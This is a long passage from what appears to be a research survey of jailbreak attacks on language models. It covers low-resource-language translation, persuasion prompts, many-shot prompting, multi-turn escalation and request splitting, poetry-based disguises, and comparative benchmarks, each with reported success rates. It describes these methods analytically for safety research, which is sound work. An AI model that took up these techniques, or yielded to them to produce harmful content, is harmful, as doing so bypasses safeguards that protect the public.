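In 2023, Yong and colleagues got GPT-4 to engage with about 79% of requests by trying each one in several low-resource languages. The success rate was below 15% in every language with more training data. Even in the low-resource languages, GPT-4 often just named the language or translated the request into English.

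By 2026, translation had become much less effective as a one-step attack on several commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Dylan Marx and Marcel Dunaiski of Stellenbosch University tested Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They translated the prompts with Google Translate, then translated them back into English to check them. Only 47 of 314 single requests passed their quality test in all the languages. Annotators then sorted the models' responses into three groups: safe, harmful, and nonsensical or unrelated.

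Only DeepSeek gave harmful responses to more than 10% of the single requests in any language, with 17% in isiZulu and 13% in Kiswahili. English had the lowest rate of harmful responses on every model, but the differences between languages weren't statistically significant (p = 0.089). With so few requests, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. Language did clearly affect the overall mix of responses, including how often they were nonsensical or off topic.

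A low rate of harmful responses can give a false impression of safety. Marx and Dunaiski saw this in conversations of several turns, which were much more successful than single requests. The isiXhosa and isiZulu versions got fewer harmful responses than the English ones but more gibberish, which they attribute to poor translation rather than stronger safeguards. When native speakers corrected the prompts and carried on the conversations themselves, harmful responses rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in both languages. But the speakers could also adapt to the model's replies, and human testers raised the English rate by 15 points with no translation to correct. The gibberish is good evidence that translation quality affects the results, but the human test can't show how much.

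Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared translating a request with a control, repeating it in English. Each approach had 36 tries at each of 100 requests from JailbreakBench. On the older Llama 2, translation succeeded on 71 requests and repetition on nine. On the newer GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, translation succeeded on none, while repetition succeeded on eight and six respectively.

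The Hausa results are an exception. Said and Sani found that translating a present-tense request into Hausa raised GPT-5.1's share of unsafe answers from 38% to 70%. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in Hausa than in English. The researchers suggest that uncertainty about the language may have made Claude more cautious. The requests were often milder than standard test requests, and people rather than software wrote the Hausa. Either difference could help explain why translation worked on GPT-5.1 but failed in the other tests. A developer can't safely conclude from tests in four languages that its model is safe in another.

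Even when a translated request gets past a refusal, the answer may be poor. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) compared how often models refused with how harmful their answers were, using the grader that Souly and colleagues built. For many attacks that used ciphers or low-resource languages, the answers were much less harmful than the refusal rates alone would suggest. The paper suggests that these inputs probably lower the quality of the response. It warns that such attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at these languages and ciphers.

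### Persuasion

Another plain approach is to give the model a reason to help. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues automated this in an attack called Persuasive Adversarial Prompts. Another model rewrites a harmful request using persuasion techniques people use on each other, such as appealing to an expert's authority. The attack doesn't use the target's replies to improve the prompt. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a test based on US crimes, found that this attack, using only five techniques, was nearly as effective on Gemini models as one that revises the prompt after each refusal.

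Repeating a plain request sometimes works better than persuasion. Luo and Han tried each method 80 times per request. On GPT-4o, persuasion succeeded on 41 of 100 requests and repetition on 11. On Claude Sonnet 4, persuasion succeeded on three and repetition on nine. Repetition also did better on GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, which complied so often that persuasion was hardly needed.

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tried persuasion on three much newer Anthropic models. He used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. Persuasion succeeded on 3.0% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 0.4% to Fable 5 and 7.6% to Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. The Fable 5.1 test used a different attacking model, so a better attacker may explain some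 of the increase.

Franco also applied six fixed disguises, including ciphers, a text encoding and a role-play persona, to the same requests on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts, respectively. On both models, a persuasive prompt was more than ten times as likely to work as a disguise. Part of that advantage may come from tailoring, because a model wrote the persuasive prompts for each request, while the disguises were standard transformations that developers have had years to train against. The study also didn't include unaltered requests as a control, so it can't show how much more effective persuasion was than simply asking.

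The persuasive prompts that worked on Fable 5.1 often supplied a plausible professional purpose, such as research on coercion or a novel with a violent scene. Such a purpose can change what a good answer looks like. Franco read a sample of answers that all five judges had called harmful and found that about a fifth began with a refusal or an educational framing but gave the requested content anyway. One answer described the request as emotional abuse and then listed manipulation tactics for the reader to recognize. Franco counts these answers as jailbreaks, which seems right for step-by-step instructions. A list of warning signs is harder to classify, since people who want to protect themselves need it too. The judges disagreed widely about the answers they reviewed from the whole study, with one calling 20% of them harmful and another 67%.

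### The Wharton experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested persuasion more as psychologists do, with a control for every persuasive prompt. It used seven principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was one of the researchers. For authority, the persuasive prompt said that a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help, and the control named someone who knew nothing about AI instead. Other principles included flattery, scarcity and commitment, which means getting agreement to a small request before making a bigger one.

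The team held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, 1,000 for each combination of request, principle and condition. In half of the conversations, they asked the model to insult the user, and in the other half they asked how to make lidocaine, a common local anesthetic. The model complied with 33.3% of the control prompts and 72.0% of the persuasive ones. The authority prompt raised compliance with the lidocaine request from 5% to 95%.

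Neither request is a very serious test of safety. An insult the user asked for harms nobody, and lidocaine is an ordinary medicine. When the researchers added three more insults and two more drugs, persuasion raised compliance by less, an average of 28 percentage points across 70,000 conversations. In a pilot test on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases. In the rest, the model already complied almost always or almost never.

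Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) address some of these objections in the newest version of their work, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on. Across 126,000 conversations, they asked the models how to make six regulated substances, including an opioid and an anabolic steroid. A model graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or a full method with quantities or temperatures, and its grades correlated well with those of two human raters (about 0.73).

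Compliance was 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for every principle on every model, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, which makes any effect of persuasion easier to detect. We therefore can't infer from the 51.3% how often persuasion would work on requests that models almost always refuse.

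| Principle (2026 study) | Control prompt | Persuasive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% |
| Social proof (others do it too) | 57% | 76% |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 23% | 45% |
| Authority | 25% | 35% |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% |
| Liking | 19% | 26% |

Some of these prompts were not single plain requests. The commitment prompts took two messages, and the scarcity prompts imitated a request from one computer program to another. Without those two principles, the average compliance rate rose from about 30% to 43%.

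In Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards* (2026), Lennart Meincke said that people can get around protections "with basic persuasion techniques", but for the six substances tested, asking directly would have worked better than four of those techniques. In the example that the researchers published, the control prompt for commitment was just the question of how to make the substance. Models complied with that control 47% of the time, more often than with the persuasive prompts for unity, authority, reciprocity or liking. Those four prompts did beat their own controls, which set up a similar scene or message without the persuasive element, but an attacker could use the direct question instead.

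## Laboratory tests of long prompts and persistent conversations

An attacker can make a plain request hundreds of pages long or spread it over many messages. During 2023, the most text that leading models could process at once grew from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as much as 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) found that attackers could use the extra room to jailbreak models.

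### Many-shot prompting

A many-shot prompt presents made-up examples as a long dialogue between a user and an assistant, with the attacker's real question at the end. Anil and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude 2.0, Anthropic's leading model in late 2023. Five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently on tasks ranging from insulting the user to producing violent and deceitful content. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models tested, including GPT-4, give the undesirable answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy.

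For requests about topics such as weapons and disinformation, the success rate was still rising when prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens, about the length of a short novel. The researchers counted an attack as successful if a classifier did not detect a refusal, so the rates may include some weak answers.

Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot prompting works through in-context learning, which is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. For instance, a model that sees several English sentences, each followed by a French translation, will usually translate the next one without further training. To support their explanation, Anil and colleagues show that performance on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, improves with the number of examples in the same mathematical way as the jailbreak does. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also learned faster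 from the examples, which made them easier to jailbreak.

The relation is a power law with an added constant:

average of −log P = C × n^(−α) + K

Here P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, and n is the number of examples. C sets the starting level, α sets how quickly P rises as examples are added, and K is a floor that adding examples cannot remove. Suppose, for illustration, that K is 0, α is 0.5 and a harmful answer has a 2% probability after 32 examples. Every fourfold increase in n then halves −log P, so the probability rises to about 14% after 128 examples and 38% after 512.

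This formula looks like the one for scrambled requests, but n counts the examples inside a single attempt, whereas N counted separate attempts. Adding examples makes that attempt more likely to succeed.

### Attempts to stop it

Ordinary safety training made Claude 2.0 less likely to give a harmful answer when the prompt had no examples, which raises C in the formula. But training barely changed α, so harmful answers still became more likely as examples were added. With an α of 0.5, an attacker would need four times as many examples if C doubled, which might be enough to protect a model that can't read very long prompts.

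Anil and colleagues then trained models specifically on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples. They used either supervised learning (imitating harmless answers) or reinforcement learning (scoring the model's own answers and rewarding harmless ones). Much as before, C rose and α hardly changed with either method.

Placing a written warning about jailbreaks before and after the prompt was a much simpler defense and worked better. It cut the success rate of a 205-example attack on deception requests from 61% to 2%, while adding examples of an assistant refusing harmful questions only reduced it to 54%. The researchers didn't measure whether the warning made the model less helpful with harmless long prompts, and left that for later work.

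The basic attack also needs developer access to the model. When Anil and colleagues wrote, the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps didn't let users insert a made-up conversation history.

Later results are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama-3.1-8B. *PANDAS* (2025) tested a refined version of the attack on open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, and found that more examples didn't consistently raise the success rate. The attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B with 64 examples. The paper suggests that models of this size may make poor use of very long prompts, or that developers may have trained them against attacks with a particular number of examples. The two papers' findings may be compatible, because a harmful answer can become steadily more probable without appearing more often in a modest number of tests.

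### Is a long prompt a complex one?

Many-shot prompts are complex by any measure that adds up the improbability of a whole text, because they are so long. The longest ones that Anil and colleagues tried on harmful requests were more than 100 times the length of the average jailbreak prompt that people shared online in 2023. A filter could easily flag them for length, but it would also flag legitimate long prompts, such as those containing a whole book.

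These prompts seem to work because their examples cover a variety of harmful subjects, not because they are long. When the real question was about deception and all the examples were about discrimination, the attack failed. When the examples came from every category except deception, it worked as well as it did with examples about deception. The CipherChat experiment also suggests that length isn't necessary, since its plain-English version needed only three examples of compliance, though it almost never worked without them.

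Making the prompts look less like chatbot conversations didn't prevent the attack either. Anil and colleagues swapped the labels for the user and the assistant, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". If anything, these changes made the attack more effective. The researchers suggest this was because the altered format differed more from the safety training data, which would be a small case of mismatched generalization.

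Adding other jailbreaks to a many-shot attack could reduce the number of examples needed. Instructions that set helpfulness against safety raised the success rate at every prompt length. An optimized suffix had a large effect on a prompt with no examples but a much smaller effect on a long one. Disguise can therefore shorten the attack but isn't necessary for it to work.

A developer could limit the length of prompts, but this would make the model less useful to ordinary users. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) cites earlier work in which performance on ordinary tasks kept improving as prompts grew longer, up to a million tokens.

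### Escalation, splitting and persistence

A user can also get harmful help from a model through a conversation in which no message is odd. Researchers often group such attacks as "multi-turn" jailbreaks (a turn is one message and its reply), but they work in different ways.

In gradual escalation, the user begins with a harmless question on a related subject and moves toward the forbidden question in small steps. In splitting, the user divides a harmful task into parts that look harmless and then combines the answers. With either method, the user may never see a refusal. Persistence, in the strict sense, means asking again in the same conversation after the model refuses, perhaps in different words or with a new reason.

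A filter that checks each message separately may miss escalation or splitting, while a monitor that covers the whole conversation has more evidence. Persistence, by contrast, may start with an openly harmful message, and the refusal itself is a warning sign.

The commitment prompts in the 2026 Wharton study were a simple controlled test of escalation. Getting a model to first agree to a smaller request raised compliance more than any other persuasion principle did. In-context learning could explain this, though the study didn't test that explanation. The model's earlier agreement would become an example for it to continue, much like the invented examples in a many-shot prompt.

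In *Many-Turn Jailbreaking*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after a jailbreak attempt. They attacked 15 mostly older models with one harmful question, using optimized suffixes or one of three other automated methods, then asked an unrelated harmful question in plain words. Depending on the method, an average of 9% to 12% of the test's questions failed as openers but got a harmful answer as follow-ups. Each question was asked about ten times as a follow-up and only once as an opener, so the extra chances probably explain some of that gain.

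### Splitting a request into ordinary questions

Chan, Ri and colleagues (2025), in *Speak Easy*, tested whether people without technical skills could get dangerous help through ordinary use of a chatbot. To learn what makes an answer dangerous, they first had twenty people rate the harmfulness of 160 versions of ten jailbreak answers, altered to be more or less actionable, informative, coherent and concise. Informativeness most influenced how harmful the raters found an answer, followed by actionability (giving clear steps that someone can follow). Coherence and conciseness had almost no influence.

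The researchers built a measure called HarmScore from the two qualities that mattered. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer gets:

HarmScore = √(actionability × informativeness)

Both qualities are scored from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 0.9 for actionability and 0.1 for informativeness gets 0.3 overall, whereas a simple average would be 0.5. The formula penalizes an answer that has plenty of steps but little relevant information, or the reverse. It doesn't check whether the information is correct, so a confidently written but useless recipe could still score highly.

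The attack splits a harmful request into several questions and asks each one in several languages. It translates the answers into English, picks the most useful answer to each question and combines them. On GPT-4o, the average attack success rate across four sets of harmful requests was 9.2% for direct requests and 55.5% with the attack. The average HarmScore rose from 0.18 to 0.76.

Chan and colleagues also added the method to two automated attacks, one of which uses optimized suffixes. This raised the attacks' success rates by an average of 31 percentage points across GPT-4o and two large open models. Ordinary questions in ordinary languages could thus make an attack that already used disguise much more successful.

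These results don't show how much of the gain comes from splitting the request. Three questions in six languages, for example, would produce 18 answers, while a direct request produces one. Chan and colleagues found that more questions and more languages made the final answer more harmful, but adding either also gives the attacker more answers to choose from. The method is also less ordinary than it sounds, because specially trained models chose the best answers, whereas a person would have to read and judge them.

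Splitting a harmful request into separate questions also doesn't fit the definition of a jailbreak well. If it would be appropriate for the model to answer each question for a student, then its refusal training hasn't failed on any of them, and the harm comes from how the user combines the answers. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model refuse some innocent questions or work out what a series of them is for.

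### Conversations written by people

Li and colleagues (2024) used people instead of programs to hold the conversations. Their human testers succeeded more than 70% of the time against defenses whose developers had reported single-digit success rates under automated attacks that used one message. The earlier tests had therefore greatly underestimated what a determined person could do. It's unclear how much of the difference came from using several messages, since people may also be better attackers than the programs were.

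The researchers published 537 of the successful conversations, which others have since reused. For *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski selected 55 whose machine translations were good and sent the users' messages, in order, to seven commercial models. The messages stayed the same whatever the model replied.

| Language | Lowest rate of harmful responses | Highest rate of harmful responses |
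|---|---|---|
| English | 52.7% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 83.6% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Afrikaans | 60.0% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 78.2% (GPT-4o mini) |
| Kiswahili | 41.8% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) | 70.9% (DeepSeek-V3) |

These rates aren't directly comparable with the study's rates for single requests, which came from a different set. Every conversation in the table had also already worked on at least one model, so the rates show that successful conversations often transfer to other models, but not how often a new conversation would succeed.

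The fixed scripts usually succeeded even though they couldn't be changed after a refusal, so constant adjustment to the model's replies wasn't essential. Some of the messages may still contain a new approach that the original tester wrote after a refusal.

When people continued the conversations themselves, with up to ten messages, the largest rise was in Afrikaans, from 69% to 89%. Adapting to the model's answers probably helped, but the comparison isn't strict because the testers judged for themselves whether their conversations had produced something harmful.

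### Cisco's tests

The broadest recent comparison comes from Cisco, a networking company that also sells AI security products. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 attacks in which the attacker could adapt over several messages. They accessed the models through developer interfaces, without the extra filters that a finished product might have. The table shows attack success rates for seven of the models.

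| Model | Single message | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Attacks spread over several messages succeeded much more often than single prompts on most of these models, but much less often on Amazon's Nova models. The single prompts used a collection of known tricks, including impersonation and paraphrase, rather than plain requests, and Cisco had chosen them partly because they often worked. The Nova models may be weak against those tricks, so the result doesn't mean that talking to one for longer makes it safer. Conley and Chang say their comparison shows where risk is concentrated, not what causes it.

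They also divided the longer attacks into five types. Role-play had the highest average success rate, at 30%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20%. Splitting, misdirection and reframing a request after a refusal fell in between. The model being attacked mattered far more than the type of attack. Within each type, the success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

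Cisco has a commercial interest in these results. In its summary of the report, it argues that protection has to move outside the model, to tools such as filters and monitoring, and says that the findings inform products like Cisco AI Defense. The company's earlier study of eight open models also found that attacks using several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as those using one. Cisco's commercial interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but the company chose the prompts and labeled the outcomes itself.

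The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (July 2026), which drew on Wall Street Journal reporting, says Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns by gradually steering the conversation. The article gives success rates of 8% to 88% across 15 models, but these match the figures in Cisco's May report, which cover many kinds of harm and don't come from a five-turn test on biological weapons. The article doesn't give a separate success rate for the five-turn test or say how specific the answers were, so the test is evidence that escalation can work on this subject, but not of how often it does.

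Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, said that no model can be completely protected from a sufficiently persistent user. However, some models make persistence expensive. In July 2026, the safety research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack the group ran, and it found no universal jailbreak (one strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain) for less than an estimated $14,000. Finding a universal jailbreak is harder than getting one harmful answer, so the result doesn't contradict Cisco's.

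### Asking again or starting again

An attacker who meets a refusal can keep arguing in the same chat or resample, which means trying the same request in a new chat. The new chat has no record of the earlier refusal, so the request has the same chance of success as before. The experiments that sent unchanged requests hundreds of times measured resampling, not the effect of continued arguing.

Staying in the same conversation after a refusal could help or hurt a jailbreak attempt. The user can learn from the refusal what the model objected to and change that part. But the refusal also stays in the text the model reads and may serve as an example of how to respond. The refusals that Anil and colleagues added had a small effect of this kind, although 205 examples of compliance counteracted them.

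Testing whether persistence helps would require comparing it with the same number of fresh attempts at the same requests. The gain from fresh attempts is fairly predictable. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the power law seen in repeated attempts to requests that have only a tiny chance of success on each try. Biroli adds that in a finite set of requests, the share that has not yet succeeded shrinks exponentially once only the hardest request is left.

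Cisco's figures allow a rough check of whether extra chances explain the higher success rates of attacks that use several messages. For a given average success rate, five independent attempts gain the most when every request is equally hard. Five attempts could therefore raise Claude Opus 4.5's single-message rate of 2.2% to at most 10.5%, close to the 11.2% that Cisco found with several messages. The limit for GPT-5.4 is about 13%, roughly half of its actual 24.7%. If the single messages and the longer attacks had made the same requests, extra chances could account for nearly all of the increase on Claude Opus 4.5 but not on GPT-5.4. However, the requests differed, and five is only an illustrative number of attempts.

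Conley and Chang, like Marx and Dunaiski, showed that conversations made of readable messages can succeed, often on models that refuse most single requests. Neither study compared arguing with a model after a refusal with asking again in a new chat, so their results don't show whether continuing helps an attacker.

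## Side-by-side comparisons and the features that matter

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one or two attacks, and each experiment used its own requests, models and judge. A few studies have run many attacks under the same conditions, which makes it easier to tell whether disguised attacks work better.

### Seventeen attacks on the same questions

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu et al., 2025) ran 17 attacks on nine models, using the same 160 forbidden questions and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. It tested some attacks only on the five small open models, so the table gives each attack's average success rate on those five, along with its rate on GPT-4 where the study tested it.

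| Attack | Five small open models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written template improved by random search | 85% | 74% |
| Human-written prompts evolved by a program | 70% | Not tested |
| Unchanged question under 50 generation settings | 68% | Not tested |
| Optimized suffix | 57% | Not tested |
| Rewriting by another model, exploring several versions at once | 57% | 71% |
| Rewriting by another model, one version at a time | 53% | 80% |
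| Harmless-looking synonyms | 52% | 79% |
| Popular persona prompt | 41% | 62% |
| Unchanged question, asked directly | 40% | 38% |
| Translation into Zulu | 13% | 76% |
| Base64, a standard text encoding | 6% | 49% |

Disguised attacks ranked first and second, but the unchanged question ranked third when the researchers varied settings such as temperature. Base64, the most heavily disguised text, ranked last. Small models often can't read encodings or Zulu, which probably explains why both attacks worked much better on GPT-4.

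The comparison uses the same questions, models and judge throughout, but the number of tries differs. Base64 and Zulu each got one try per question, while the rewriting attacks could revise their prompts up to 50 times and the suffix search ran for 500 rounds. The unchanged question also got 50 tries when the settings varied, so its 68% isn't comparable with the 40% for asking directly.

The averages also combine very different questions. Across all nine models, direct questions about illegal activities got harmful answers 3% of the time, and the attacks raised this to an average of 42%. Direct questions about political activities already succeeded 86% of the time, and the attacks lowered the rate to 70%. Base64 may therefore still have helped with serious requests, even though its average across the nine models was 16%, well below the 42% for asking directly.

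A jailbreak can succeed less often than a direct question if the model has learned to refuse the jailbreak itself. Chu and colleagues suspect this happens with strongly trained models such as Llama 3.1, which refused the popular persona prompt every time but answered 39% of the direct questions.

Added defenses changed the ranking again. With eight defenses combined, the attacks that started from human-written prompts fell to about 0% success, including the one at the top of the table. The attack using harmless-looking synonyms still succeeded 36% of the time, and the two rewriting methods 16% and 19%. Chu and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, since prompts derived from the same few templates resemble each other and are easy to recognize. One of the eight defenses, a perplexity filter, made a difference by itself to only two of the 16 attacks tested against it, Zulu and the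 optimized suffixes.

### Attacks chosen by people

People don't usually apply one method mechanically to a list of questions. In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) let 48 master's students in Rome choose their own methods in a red-teaming exercise, where people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Each student had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English, and the conversations were mostly in Italian. The nine tasks ranged from getting information that could cause physical harm to extracting a hidden word. The researchers labeled the methods used in all 1,364 conversations.

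| Type of method | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger strings found by programs in earlier studies | 51 | 23.5% |
| Planting false premises, examples of compliance or gradual steps | 198 | 17.2% |
| Role-play and fictional or harmless-sounding settings | 696 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 14.4% |
| Distraction and overload | 289 | 13.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 624 | 11.9% |
| Claims of special privileges | 100 | 11.0% |
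| Encoding and obfuscation | 139 | 9.4% |
| No technique | 110 | 6.4% |

Trigger strings and encoding, both forms of disguise, ranked first and last among the techniques, but the differences are small for samples of this size. The trigger strings succeeded 12 times in 51 conversations, so their lead over the next type could easily be due to chance, as could the gap between encoding and no technique. The encoding category also includes paraphrases, which aren't disguised in this report's sense.

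The rates don't isolate the effect of each method, because most conversations combined several methods and the students chose which to use on each task. Some tasks were much easier than others. Attempts to get around an arbitrary restriction in the model's instructions succeeded 48% of the time, compared with about 14% for all conversations.

Some combinations did better than any single type in the table. The best pair of techniques, both of which gave the model conflicting goals, succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations. But there's no sign that wordier attacks did better, since successful conversations averaged 169 words, compared with 177 across all conversations.

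### Comparisons on newer models

The industry group MLCommons tests models with pairs of prompts, a harmful request and a jailbroken version of the same request. Its latest test, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), applied eleven known attacks to 264 requests on eight open models. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% for the original requests to 18.7% for the jailbroken versions. Role-play attacks, template attacks and attacks that wrap the request in another format had some of the highest success rates.

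Nearly all of the increase came from three smaller models, whose rate rose by about 21 percentage points on average. The average change for the five larger models was roughly zero, and three of them gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbroken prompts than to the originals. Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, errors by the automated judges, and refusals triggered by prompts that look like jailbreaks. If the last reason is right, a well-known disguise can now make a harmful request less likely to succeed.

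The contrast was sharper on commercial models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco's study of three Claude models, also tested attacks in which another model rewrites the request based on the target's answers. The strongest of these succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.0% of requests to Fable 5. The study's fixed disguises succeeded only 80 times on Opus 4.8, which is at most about 1% of requests.

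The rewriting attack got more tries per request than the disguises, but about half of its successes on Fable 5 came in the first of up to three rounds, so it usually didn't need a long search. Franco describes the remaining weakness as "contextual, not lexical", meaning the attacks changed the apparent situation rather than encoding the words.

### Harmful requests in verse

Comparing whole attacks doesn't show which part of a prompt makes it work, because a persona prompt and a cipher differ in many ways at once. Researchers have come closest to separating the parts in a series of studies on poetry.

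In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025), the researchers wrote 20 poems that expressed harmful requests through metaphor and ended with an explicit instruction. They sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the answers were unsafe. The poems count as disguised attacks, although a human reader could usually recognize the request.

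To test whether the effect depended on skilled writing, Bisconti and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 MLCommons test requests into verse. The rate of unsafe answers was 8.1% for the prose originals and 43.1% for the poems. Three open models judged the answers, and people checked a sample. The judges were told to count "affirmative or compliant engagement" with a harmful request as unsafe, so the rates may include some answers of little practical use.

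The effect varied widely by developer. Verse raised the rate from 10% to 72% on DeepSeek's models and from 9% to 66% on Google's, but only from 1.8% to 8.7% on OpenAI's and from 2.1% to 5.2% on Anthropic's. On Claude Haiku 4.5, it lowered the rate from 2.3% to 0.6%, so the title's claim that the method is universal is overstated.

The converted poems worked less often on smaller models in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, succeeding 6.1% of the time on GPT-5, 3.7% on GPT-5 mini and 1.5% on GPT-5 nano. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may be unable to work out the request behind the metaphor, or may refuse unusual prompts more readily. The first explanation would resemble GPT-3.5's failure with ciphers in the CipherChat test.

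### Taking the poems apart

The 2025 study didn't determine which features of the poems mattered. Members of the same group investigated this in *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), using Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Across the full set of requests, the model answered unsafely 10.44% of the time when the requests were in prose and 46.92% of the time when they were in verse.

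The researchers then ran an ablation, an experiment that removes one feature at a time to see whether the result changes. Using 30 poems and their prose originals, they removed poetic devices from poems that had worked and added them to prose requests that the model had refused. They began with individual sound effects such as alliteration, then changed all the sound effects together. Next they tested word choice, sentence structure, rhyme, meter and imagery, and they also tried combinations. A device counted as a cause only if changing it consistently changed whether the answer was safe.

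No single device passed that test. Changing one device altered the outcome about 16% of the time on average, in either direction. For example, removing rhyme led the model to refuse 5 of the 30 poems, while adding rhyme to the prose led it to answer 7 of 30 requests that it had refused.

The seven successes did not depend on rhyme itself. To make the lines rhyme, the researchers had replaced words that typically trigger a refusal with rhyming synonyms. They then tested vocabulary directly. Moving the harmful terms from the prose into the poems changed the safety of the answers, but substituting moderately neutral terms did not.

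Vocabulary doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, though. One poem about a cyberattack kept working as the researchers removed several of its metrical devices, leaving little more than a metaphor. The model refused only after they removed nearly everything poetic. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that these jailbreaks work by combining unusual style with softer words, and that no particular device is necessary or sufficient. They also cite follow-up research in which folktales worked slightly better than poems, so verse isn't necessary.

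The samples are too small to support fine distinctions. A result of 5 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%. The edits didn't isolate single features either, since removing a rhyme usually alters the words, rhythm and sentence structure too. Any rewording might change some of the model's answers, so the 16% average is hard to interpret without knowing how often a neutral paraphrase would change them.

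Length could also explain the effect, because the poems averaged 3.3 times the length of the prose. The effect nearly vanished in a separate set of 20 pairs that the researchers used to set up their methods, where Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to seven poems and six prose versions. Twenty pairs are too few to rule out a large effect, but the result is a reason not to assume that verse helps with every kind of request.

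### Strange style or missing alarm words?

The poetry results have two possible explanations. A poem's unusual features may add up until the prompt no longer resembles the requests the model learned to refuse, or the poem may work mainly because it leaves out the words the model associates with harm. The difference matters for defense because a filter for strange text could catch only prompts that work the first way.

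The vocabulary explanation has somewhat better support. Changing the harmful terms was the only change that clearly affected the answers on its own, and it also accounted for the apparent effect of adding rhyme. Chu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1, where translation into Zulu succeeded more often on questions about terrorist content than the attack that did best overall. They suggest that the model reacts to specific English phrases, which translation removes and the other attack leaves in the prompt.

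Tone can make a jailbreak more effective even when the prompt looks ordinary. *Say It Differently* (2025) tested eleven styles of phrasing and found that fearful, curious and compassionate styles were especially effective and could get past safeguards more reliably than hostile ones. This fits with models reacting to alarming language, but a frightened or compassionate user also gives the model a reason to help, so the result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from vocabulary alone.

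Strangeness alone isn't enough to make a jailbreak work, because some of the strangest-looking prompts do badly. Base64 came last on the small models that Chu and colleagues tested, and fixed disguises rarely worked on the Claude models. An unfamiliar style could still work where a familiar cipher fails.

Jailbreaks don't always need to remove alarming words either. Optimized suffixes, many-shot prompts and simple repetition all leave the harmful question unchanged. Past-tense and future-tense requests use much the same vocabulary and look equally ordinary, so neither feature easily explains the gap in their success rates.

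A better test would vary style and vocabulary separately. It would compare prose and verse prompts of the same length, each written once with the harmful terms and once with softer ones, and include neutral paraphrases as a control. The 30-pair experiment tried parts of this design, but had too few prompts to measure how much each feature contributes.

### Looking for a common cause inside the model

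Attacks that look different could still affect a model in the same way. Researchers investigate this by training small classifiers, called probes, on the numbers a model computes as it processes text. A probe can be trained to predict, for example, whether a jailbreak will succeed.

Sorokoletova and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3-14B's attention, which determines how much each new token draws on earlier ones. They reduced each prompt's attention patterns to 72 measures of how strongly different groups of layers attended to different kinds of words at the start, middle and end of the answer.

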